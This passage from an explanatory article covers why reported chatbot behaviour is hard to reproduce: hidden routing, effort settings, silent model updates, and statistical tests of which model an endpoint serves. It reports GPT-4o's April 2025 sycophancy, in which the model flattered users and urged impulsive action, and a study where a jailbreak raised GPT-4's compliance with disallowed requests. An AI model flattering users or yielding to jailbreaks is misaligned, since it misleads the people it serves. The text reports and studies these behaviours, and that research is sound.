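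The confirmation also did not establish which model had written any particular reply. Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft as saying that people who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had experienced an "early version" of GPT-4, which may have behaved differently from the version that OpenAI released. According to Branwen, a Microsoft manager had mentioned falling back on small models to save money, so some of the replies in circulation may have come from those models.

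### Reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, usually where the user can't see them. It then predicts the answer from text that includes these steps. The reasoning effort setting controls roughly how much of this reasoning the model writes, so changing the setting also changes the text the answer is based on. Two people who use the same snapshot and prompt but different effort settings can therefore run quite different tests.

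The default effort can change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify an effort runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5 but ran at "high" on Opus 5. A developer who hasn't set an effort and updates only the model's name therefore lowers the effort as well.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a tester measures how often each model makes a certain error.

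| Effort | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10% | 7% |
| High | 4% | 3% |

The newer model is better at both effort levels. But if the tester leaves out the effort setting, the older model runs at high effort and fails 4% of the time, while the newer one runs at medium effort and fails 7% of the time. The tester would wrongly report that the newer model is worse.

Setting both models to "high" may not make them think for equally long. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels, and advises developers to retest several levels. A careful tester would record how many tokens each model used as well as the setting.

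Some old reports involve settings that the new model doesn't offer. Opus 5 let developers turn thinking off at effort levels up to "high", but Opus 5.5 always has it on and returns an error if a request tries to disable it. Checking a report about Opus 5 with thinking off therefore requires Opus 5 itself. Anthropic is also testing a feature that lets developers change the effort level between messages, so a single effort level may not describe a whole conversation.

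The setting matters more for some questions than for others. Wang and colleagues found a significant effect on benchmark accuracy in only one of eight comparisons, which suggests that many standard questions don't need much thought. Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the car wash question, may be more sensitive to the setting.

In chat apps, the controls depend on the plan. Since August 2026, free ChatGPT users have had a "Think" button and paying subscribers have had a slider for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. A screenshot of the answer alone doesn't show whether the user pressed the button or where the slider was set.

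### Routing in ChatGPT

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it presented several models as one. A fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model answered the harder ones, and a program called a router chose between them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer needed to pick the right model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the question needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Adding those words to a reported prompt could therefore change which model answered. If the answer improved, a tester could not tell whether the words had helped the same model or sent the prompt to a better one.

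OpenAI also kept training the router on new data, including how often users switched models and which responses they preferred. The same prompt could therefore go to one model in August and another in October, even if neither model had changed.

Some users found the router opaque and complained that it didn't always choose the most capable model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI responded by letting them select "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking". OpenAI also let users see which model had written a reply by holding the pointer over the "Regenerate" button (The Decoder shows an example). This was useful to anyone preparing a report, but an ordinary screenshot wouldn't include the model's name.

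In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing model switching for sensitive or emotional messages. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the app might move such messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The app switched models for individual messages, then returned to the model the user had chosen. A chat labelled GPT-4o could therefore contain a few replies from GPT-5, most likely in the exchanges that people would screenshot. This may partly explain why Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred a delusional user to outside help far more often on the website than through the API, although outsiders can't confirm this.

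Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free and Go users to a reasoning model and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. A free user who repeated a difficult question from November might then have got a worse answer only because the question no longer went to a reasoning model.

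With GPT-5.5, OpenAI let a company's administrators redirect reasoning requests made in "Auto" to a smaller model, Thinking mini. So employees at two companies could have selected "Auto", typed the same question and received answers from models of different sizes.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has let voice mode pass web searches and difficult questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, so a spoken answer may not depend only on the voice model.

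### Fallback to another model

Providers also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. In April 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant Mini the new ChatGPT fallback for people who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.3 Instant. Users couldn't select it (TechRadar, *ChatGPT's hidden backup model just got smarter*). Someone who got an odd reply from it late in a long session couldn't choose that model again the next morning.

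Usage limits can also spoil a careful test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send GPT-5.5 160 messages every three hours before the app switched to a mini version. If a tester did the 299 runs needed to look for a failure that occurs 1% of the time, all within three hours, the last 139 would go to the mini model. If the mini model failed 10% of the time, the tester would expect about 15 or 16 failures, a rate of around 5%, but only one or two would come from the model under test. Pausing at the limit would avoid the problem. OpenAI has since removed the limit on everyday text chats for free and Go users, but other limits remain.

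Anthropic offers developers a different kind of fallback. Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers, which are separate programs that can decline requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The developer can show the user the refusal or have another model retry the request, including one that Anthropic recommends for that type of request. One app built on Opus 5.5 may therefore refuse a question that another such app answers using a different model.

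Switching models mid-conversation can also remove information. Only certain newer models can read Opus 5.5's hidden reasoning. If the conversation moves to any other model, Anthropic's API drops the earlier reasoning with no error message, though developers can turn on a test feature that reports when this happens. The new model then receives only the messages between the user and Opus 5.5.

### The failure rate of a mixed system

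Suppose a chat app sends 80% of requests to a fast model that fails 30% of the time, and 20% to a reasoning model that fails 2% of the time. The failure rate for the whole app is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244

or 24.4%. This is a correct description of the app but not of either model. A developer who then tests the reasoning model through the API will find a rate of 2% and may think that the users exaggerated.

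Almost all the failures that people post will come from the fast model, which handles 80% of requests but produces 98% of failures (24 of the 24.4 per 100 requests). If the company later sends half of all requests to each model, the app's failure rate drops from 24.4% to 16%. Users would probably say that "the model" had improved, though neither model had changed.

How the app assigns requests to models also affects what each user sees. If it picks a model at random for each run, a user has a 6% chance of seeing no failures in ten runs (0.756^10). If it instead assigns models by plan, and 80% of users always get the fast model, that chance is 3% for those users, 82% for users on the reasoning model, and 19% across all users. The average failure rate is still 24.4%, but users on different plans will disagree much more often about whether the problem exists, and running more tests on one account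 will never reveal the other group's rate.

If the router chooses a model based on the prompt, everyone who sends the original prompt unchanged may get the fast model, which might fail 30% of the time. Someone who adds "think carefully" may get the reasoning model, which might fail 2% of the time. Testers should therefore repeat the original prompt before changing its wording, and group their results by model when the app shows which one answered.

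## Changes to a hosted model over time

A checker who selects the same model and reasoning effort as in the report may still be testing a different system, because companies often update hosted models without renaming them. People argued publicly about this in mid-2023, when many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the users' reports. OpenAI offered March and June versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through its API, so the researchers could ask both versions of each model the same questions. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from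 solving a simple maths problem 98% of the time to just 2%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, looked at the test data and found that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a list, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, although neither can do the maths. More generally, if a model answers "prime" a share a of the time whatever the number, it will be right on a share a of the primes and 1 − a of the composite (non-prime) numbers. On a list with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

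(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 50%

for any value of a. A change in a from 0.976 to 0.024 would produce the reported collapse without any change in mathematical ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers for their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* Each number was the product of two primes above 30, so a model couldn't tell from the last digit that it was composite. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they usually guessed.

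Chen and colleagues had a different explanation. They had asked the models to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 did not do so, and its average response shrank from 821 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same behaviour but thought it made little difference, because the March version had mostly only appeared to reason. Given the number 19997, it listed the primes to try and stated that none divided the number, but did not carry out any of the divisions.

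The final version of the paper, published in 2024, added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model would score 51% by calling nearly every number composite, so the new test supports the reply's account of the June version. The March version scored well above guessing. The added composites were random, and many had small factors that the March version may have been able to spot.

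The reply also criticized the coding test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% on 50 easy programming problems, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. But their prompt had asked for only the code, so the June version was worse at following that instruction, and a program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

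Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model gains mostly in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which companies adjust regularly through cheaper fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can suppress an ability or bring it out, so a worse answer to one prompt doesn't show that the model has lost the ability. They add that this doesn't help users whose prompts no longer work. User reports are nearly always about behaviour, and GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

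Chen and colleagues also asked the models 100 questions that they were supposed to refuse. This test got less attention, but it is the most relevant to reports of misbehaviour. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 hardly changed with the jailbreak, going from 100% to 96%. Someone who copied the jailbreak prompt from a genuine March screenshot and tried it on the June version of GPT-4 would probably have got a refusal.

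### What can change behind a name

A company can change a hosted model in several ways, and a later checker has a different remedy for each.

| Change | Example | What a later checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the old name | In October 2024, OpenAI's API name "gpt-4o" moved from a May version to an August version | Use the older dated snapshot, if the company still offers it |
| New system prompt | OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in ChatGPT on April 27, 2025 | Add the old prompt to an API request, if somebody saved it |
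| New default setting | The default reasoning effort is "high" on Claude Opus 5 and "medium" on Opus 5.5 | Set the old value by hand |
| Retirement | xAI no longer offers Grok 3 | Look for saved responses |

A dated snapshot lets a checker test whether a model update explains why a reported failure no longer appears. Suppose a user reports a failure in June, the company updates the model in July, and a checker runs the prompt 50 times on each version in August. If the June snapshot fails 15 times and the current version never does, the update probably removed the behaviour. If neither version fails, the original response was either rare or depended on something the report left out, such as earlier messages. A checker who has only a model name that always points to the latest version can test only that version, and 50 good responses from it would fit both explanations.

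A snapshot fixes the weights but not the filters, software or hardware around them, and a company can introduce faults while serving unchanged weights. A snapshot is also useful only while the company keeps it available. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. Michaelov and colleagues point out that both versions of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number test are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

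Retiring a model can also prevent researchers from comparing it with another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used conversations about political questions collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 and from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first follow-up pressing it to take one. When pressed again, it took a position with 56% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal and 68% of those who presented themselves as moderately liberal, and did so less often with other users. The comparison with Grok 4.3 was possible only because the researcher had kept the February conversations.

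Published test scores can also be out of date. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' descriptions of their models quote scores on trustworthiness tests without giving the test date, and often repeat the same score for later versions. A checker who uses such a score as a baseline may be comparing a new version's behaviour with an old version's score.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

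In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. Users found the new version far too flattering. OpenAI first described it as "overly flattering or agreeable" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

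The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

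OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Its automated tests of behaviour and ability generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on signals such as ratings and usage, which can reward flattery.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users who were trying to cause harm.
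- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The complaints that followed were more like the testers' impressions than controlled evaluations, but they pointed to a real fault that the measurements had missed.

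The version of GPT-4o that a ChatGPT user got depended on the day, as the table shows.

| Date in 2025 | System behind "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version, except for users in the trial |
| April 24–25 | Earlier or new version, during the rollout |
| April 25 to late on April 27 | New version |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | New version with a changed system prompt |
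| April 28–29 | New or earlier version, during the rollback |
| After the rollback | Earlier version |

Someone who saw a flattering reply on April 26 and tried the same prompt on April 30 was therefore using different weights under the same name. Even someone who tried it on the morning of April 28 would have been using a system prompt that OpenAI had changed to suppress the flattery. The earlier version could still flatter people sometimes, but its failure rate can't be used to estimate the withdrawn version's. Neither of OpenAI's accounts offered outsiders a way to run the withdrawn version, so saved conversations are the main public evidence of how it behaved.

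OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, list their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Monitoring a model for months

Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that researchers need to question chatbots regularly, for example every day or week, because they can't find out later what a chatbot would have told people. The largest published example is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 573 questions about the US presidential election and asked each in 22 ways, which gave more than 12,000 prompts. It sent most of them to 12 models nearly every day from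 July to November 2024. The models all predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the results are out of date, but the method still applies.

Cen and colleagues needed a way to compare millions of free-form answers. They used a small language model to turn each response into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured how far each day's embedding was from the average for the same model and prompt. The measure was the cosine distance,

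1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 if the two lists u and v point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A lasting jump in this distance suggests that something about the system has changed.

The distance for GPT-4o jumped on October 2, when OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" to a newer snapshot. No other model changed that day. Jumps on September 3 and 24 are harder to explain. The first affected several Claude and GPT models at once, but two rival companies are unlikely to update their models on the same day, and the team was using dated snapshots of at least two of the Claude models. The team also switched to a new Perplexity model that day, so a change in its own software could be the cause. Cen and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

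The sudden changes were real but small. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically replied that it was "not possible to accurately predict" how men and women would vote. Afterwards, it apologized and said it could not predict the result. A checker who scored only whether the model refused would have seen no difference.

Small, irregular fluctuations also occurred from day to day, even at temperature zero and without web search. The team considered them unexplained, but a likely cause is the rounding differences that arise when a server handles requests in batches.

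This kind of monitoring is expensive. The study cost about $33,500, not counting credits that OpenAI and Google donated. The team also had to leave out chat apps, because the apps limited the number of messages and made it hard to turn off the influence of past chats. To test them, the team would have needed new accounts every day.

More recent studies have followed product lines across new releases. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) put 200 political questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. These shifts often coincided with new versions, so they are partly differences between successive models rather than changes within a single model. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) similarly found that newer versions of OpenAI's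 GPT models were less left-leaning across 4,000 answers.

### Five chatbots over 30 days

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, monitored the chat apps themselves, which the election study could not do. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, he used five set-ups: Mistral's app in its Think mode, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, Claude Opus 5 at high effort, and Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort.

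Each chatbot scored 40 actions by US presidents since Barack Obama for their long-term effect on the country, from −5 to +5. It also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. It gave a confidence rating and a short comment with every score. Vasilyev ran both lists twice a day in fresh temporary chats, which gave 5 × 30 × 2 × 55 = 16,500 judgments.

The second run of the day came straight after the first and used an identical prompt, so a difference between the two should reflect mostly randomness. The same-day difference is the average of

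|v(t, 1) − v(t, 2)|

over all items and days, where v(t, 1) and v(t, 2) are an item's scores in the two runs on day t. To measure drift over d days, he compared both runs on one day with both runs d days later and averaged

|v(t + d, i) − v(t, j)|

over the items, the pairs of days and the four combinations of runs i and j. Suppose a chatbot gives an action +3 and +3 on Monday and +1 and +2 on Tuesday. The same-day differences are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The four differences between the days are 2, 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.5. The excess over the same-day difference is the part that randomness within a day doesn't explain.

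In the real data, the same-day difference on the presidential actions was between 0.27 and 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude set-ups, and 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Most of this extra difference probably came from the order of the list, which Vasilyev shuffled every day but kept the same for both runs that day. Because the order and the date always changed together, the study cannot fully separate their effects.

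After the first day, the differences grew slowly. Apart from Mistral, each chatbot's scores changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points over 25 days, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points between different companies' chatbots on the same day. Two different set-ups gave the same action scores with opposite signs on the same day in only about 4% of comparisons. Vasilyev concludes that the judgments are robust, though he notes that this doesn't make them correct.

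### Three changes that users could hardly see

The daily averages also contained three changes that lasted for days or weeks.

Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but from September 18 to 24 it answered August 2026 every day except September 22. On those six days, its comments were 16% longer (82.5 characters instead of 71.0), and it rated the reforms as less effective and less disputed. It also gave 4.6% of the presidential actions a score of zero, compared with 2.1% on other days. On September 22, its comments returned to their usual length.

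Models are often wrong about themselves, so the stated cutoff alone would be poor evidence. But it agrees with the other measures, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name on those days. This was probably not Sonnet 5.5 being served before its release, because the released model gave its cutoff as June 2026.

On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. The only signs were that the incognito mode was renamed and, a day later, the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral's documentation had named the models used in the old Think mode but doesn't name the one used in the new version.

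| Mistral's responses | September 13–26 | September 27 – October 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average comment on an action | 31 characters | 90 characters |
| Average size of an action's score, ignoring its sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Average confidence about an action | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Same-day difference | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other set-ups' average score | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The average comment was longer on every day after the switch than on any day before it. A user who posted one of Mistral's blunt, confident judgments in mid-September would have had trouble getting another in October. The change could have come from new weights, a new system prompt or new tools, and outsiders can't tell which.

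On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 was more neutral at both effort levels. At maximum effort, it scored 14.3% of the actions as zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22 and 0.2% afterwards. Words such as "uncertain" and "contested" appeared in about twice as many comments. The change ended by September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, though Vasilyev kept using Opus 5.

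The cause is unknown. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the study, and the model gave the same knowledge cutoff every day. Three of the five days were also among Sonnet 5's unusual days, but this doesn't establish a common cause. Someone who asked about a single action would probably have noticed nothing. With 40 actions and two runs, Vasilyev had 80 scores a day at each effort level, enough to see about 11 zeros where he would normally have expected two at most.

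### Testing whether the days really differ

A chatbot's output varies from day to day, so six days with longer comments could be a coincidence. Vasilyev checked this with a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the day labels and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one.

Suppose a chatbot reports an unusual cutoff on two of five days. Its comments average 84 and 80 characters on those days, and 70, 71 and 72 on the others. The two group averages are 82 and 71, a difference of 11. There are ten ways to choose two days out of five:

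- The real choice, 84 and 80, gives a difference of 11.
- The other nine give smaller differences. The largest of these is about 8, from choosing 70 and 71.

Only one choice in ten gives a difference of at least 11, so the p-value is 0.1. With five days of data, this test can never give a p-value below 0.1, however large the difference is.

For Sonnet 5, Vasilyev left out September 28, when the model gave both cutoffs, and had six unusual days among the remaining 29. There are 475,020 ways to choose six days out of 29, and a computer can try them all. For the reform scores the p-value was 0.0004, meaning that only about 190 of these choices gave a difference as large as the real one. He used one average per day instead of treating every judgment as separate evidence. This is right because judgments from the same day may share a cause. Mistral's 30 days can be split into groups of 14 and 16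 in about 145 million ways, so he used a random sample of a million.

The test assumes that, if nothing had changed, any six days were equally likely to be the unusual ones. But the six days fell within a single week, and neighbouring days often resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. A stricter test would shift the whole pattern of days along the calendar. The pattern fits into the 30 days in only 24 positions, so the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.04. The return to normal on September 22 is therefore important evidence, since a slow drift would not stop for one day and then resume.

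Opus 5 is a harder case, because Vasilyev identified its five unusual days by looking at the scores. You can find such days in pure noise. If you roll a die 30 times a day for 30 days and compare the five days with the lowest averages to the rest, the difference will look extraordinary, because you have picked the most extreme of 142,506 possible sets of five days.

He therefore gave no p-values for the five days and compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with the 21 days from the release onwards. This split is less favourable to his claim because it puts four ordinary days in the "before" group, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed significantly at the 5% level. Anthropic chose the release date, so he could not adjust it to fit the scores. He may still have decided to test that date because he had seen the episode end there, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than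 the p-values suggest. A new study that named the release date in advance would avoid this problem.

The study has other limits when applied to user reports. It used one English prompt for each list, covered only three companies, and would have missed smaller changes. Vasilyev also repeated any run in which a chatbot refused or broke the required format, so the published scores would not show whether an update had made a chatbot refuse more often.

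### How open a model has to be

Michaelov and colleagues argued in March 2026 that, because of such changes, a test of a model called M is evidence about the future only if the next system called M is the same as the one tested. Researchers usually can't know whether it is the same when the model is closed, meaning that outsiders can use it only through a company's service. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem.

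A closed model is good enough to show that a system produced a certain output at least once, or to generate solutions that people can check independently. But a failure rate applies only to the version tested, which may disappear. To compare two closed models, a researcher would also need to separate each model's effects from those of the filters, prompts and tools around it. Explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings requires the weights and sometimes the training data.

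An open-weight model solves the versioning problem if somebody keeps a copy. The developer can still replace or delete the public files, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the model and to store it themselves if they can.

This advice is of limited use for most user reports, which concern closed products such as ChatGPT. A test of an open-weight model can't establish what ChatGPT did last month. Michaelov and colleagues therefore describe what a company could offer without publishing its weights:

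- Users could choose the exact version they want.
- Old versions would stay available long enough for other researchers to repeat most comparisons.
- The company would give assurances that people could trust that both conditions hold.

Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that offers all of this. Dated snapshots partly meet the first condition, but they exist mainly in APIs, and outsiders have to trust the company that a snapshot hasn't changed. If a company met all three conditions for its chat app, researchers could measure the failure rate of the whole product and check it again later, but they still couldn't tell which part of the product caused the failures. To help researchers find the cause, Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the company could also host the model without the surrounding system or let researchers control every part of that system.

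Until then, they ask researchers who use closed models to report the approximate version and the date of each test. Two people who test on the same date may still have used different systems. For example, two versions of GPT-4o were in use on April 28, 2025. If a known update came between two tests, a checker has reason not to expect the same behaviour.

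## Testing which model an endpoint serves

A saved copy of an open-weight model preserves its weights, but other people's servers may run the model differently. Many companies host the same open-weight models, so a user report about "Llama" or "Kimi K2" may involve any of these hosts. A checker who tries the prompt at another host may get different answers under the same model name.

### Why two hosts differ

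Some hosts quantize the weights to save money, which slightly changes the probability of every token. Hosts and their customers also choose different settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about odd benchmark scores for the company's Kimi K2 Thinking model. Moonshot traced many of them to the wrong temperature or top-p. Its own API now requires a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode.

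A host can also format the conversation wrongly. A language model reads one long text, so the software has to join the separate messages together and add markers that show who is speaking. The rules for doing this are called the chat template. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer sent Kimi K2 about 4,000 test requests, roughly a third of which called for a tool. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The published model, running on vLLM, produced only 218. The engineer found three faults:

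- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template pasted the list's code into the prompt.
- Some earlier tool calls had labels in an unfamiliar format. The model imitated them, and vLLM then threw away valid calls because it couldn't read the labels.

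With the faults fixed, the model made about 1,000 valid tool calls and about 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API has an extra component that prevents such calls. Before the fixes, a vLLM user could have truthfully reported that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools, while someone who checked through Moonshot's API would have found nothing wrong.

A host may serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model replacing a 70-billion-parameter one, and says a host could do this by mistake.

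### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

The simplest test is to ask the endpoint which model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. A model cannot inspect its own weights to find its name. It predicts a likely answer from its system prompt and its training text, which may include conversations with other companies' chatbots. A dishonest host can put "You are GPT-5" in the system prompt of any model. Even without deception, a model may give the wrong name because its training data contains little information about its own release.

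A change in the answer can still be a useful clue if other measures change at the same time, as they did when Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different knowledge cutoff.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

A better method is to compare the endpoint's responses with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send both the same prompts and measure how far apart the two sets of responses are. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is

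MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two responses from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two responses are. If the two systems are the same, a pair with one response from each is as similar on average as a pair from one system, so the result is zero.

The simplest kernel gives 1 if two responses match exactly and 0 if they don't. Suppose the trusted copy answers the car wash question with "walk" 90% of the time and "drive" 10%, while the endpoint answers "walk" 60% of the time and "drive" 40%.

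- Two responses from the trusted copy match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two responses from the endpoint match with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- One response from each matches with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. With this kernel, it always equals the sum, over all answers, of the squared difference between the two distributions' probabilities for that answer, here 0.3² + 0.3².

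A tester doesn't know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate the discrepancy from samples, which differ by chance even if the systems are identical. The permutation test that Vasilyev applied to days also works here, but the tester shuffles responses between the two systems instead.

Suppose the tester collects ten responses from each system. The trusted copy answers "walk" nine times and "drive" once, and the endpoint answers "walk" six times and "drive" four times. Of the 184,756 ways to split the 20 responses into two groups of ten, 56,056 give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 0.30. This result is no evidence of a difference between the systems. With 100 responses from each system in the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.00001.

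The exact-match kernel works for short answers but not for paragraphs. If no two responses are identical, every score is 0 and the test can't detect a difference between models. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer a kernel that counts the positions where two responses have the same token. For example, "You should walk there" and "You should drive there" match in three of four words.

This kernel can miss differences because it compares each position separately. Suppose one system writes "AA" half the time and "BB" half the time, while another writes "AB" and "BA" equally often. In both systems, A and B are equally likely at each position, so the discrepancy is zero even though the two never write the same text.

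Gao and colleagues tried the kernel on five open-weight models that they had deliberately quantized or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its model's text.) They used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten responses per prompt. At a 5% significance level, the test detected the changes a median of 77.4% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on code also changed its Wikipedia continuations enough for the test to detect, so a checker may detect an update even with prompts on an unrelated subject.

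### The 2024 audit of Llama hosts

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with two trusted copies, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Responses from Perplexity's version were also less varied than the trusted copy's. For example, its three continuations of a passage about a book of interviews all gave the same publisher and year, while the trusted copy's varied. Someone who repeated a prompt there might have thought a rare answer was impossible.

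The audit took place in summer 2024, and hosts have changed their models and software since then, so these results may not hold today. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

A host may have good reasons to quantize a model or add a watermark, and the changed responses may be just as good. On a programming test, the discrepancy between two hosts' responses explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. To check a user report, the checker mainly needs to know whether the failure rate differs, and can test this directly by marking each response as a failure or not and applying the exact-match kernel to the marks.

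### Newer tests

The exact-match kernel is still useful when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an AI agent's choice of tool. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) asks a model many times for a random number, a favourite number or a random letter, and uses the share of each answer as a fingerprint. Models return some "random" numbers more often than others, and which ones varies by model. Two model names with the same fingerprint don't indicate fraud, because hosts routinely list the same weights under several names.

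*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs only one response per prompt from the endpoint. The tester draws about 100 responses to the same prompt from a local copy and ranks the endpoint's response among them by the probabilities the copy assigns. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the models are the same.

A host can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheap model for only some requests. Suppose the endpoint from the car wash example uses the right model for 90% of requests and sends the other 10% to a substitute that answers "walk" only 60% of the time. The endpoint then answers "walk" 87% of the time instead of 90%, and the squared discrepancy falls from 0.18 under complete substitution to 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. In general, diverting a share ρ of requests multiplies the squared discrepancy by ρ², so at 10% the tester needs about a hundred times as many responses.

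*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model, compared with a typical response from that model. If an honest host uses an unusual temperature or system prompt, all its responses shift together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unusual at any temperature. The tester needs the claimed model's token probabilities, which outsiders can calculate only for open-weight models.

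### Unofficial resellers

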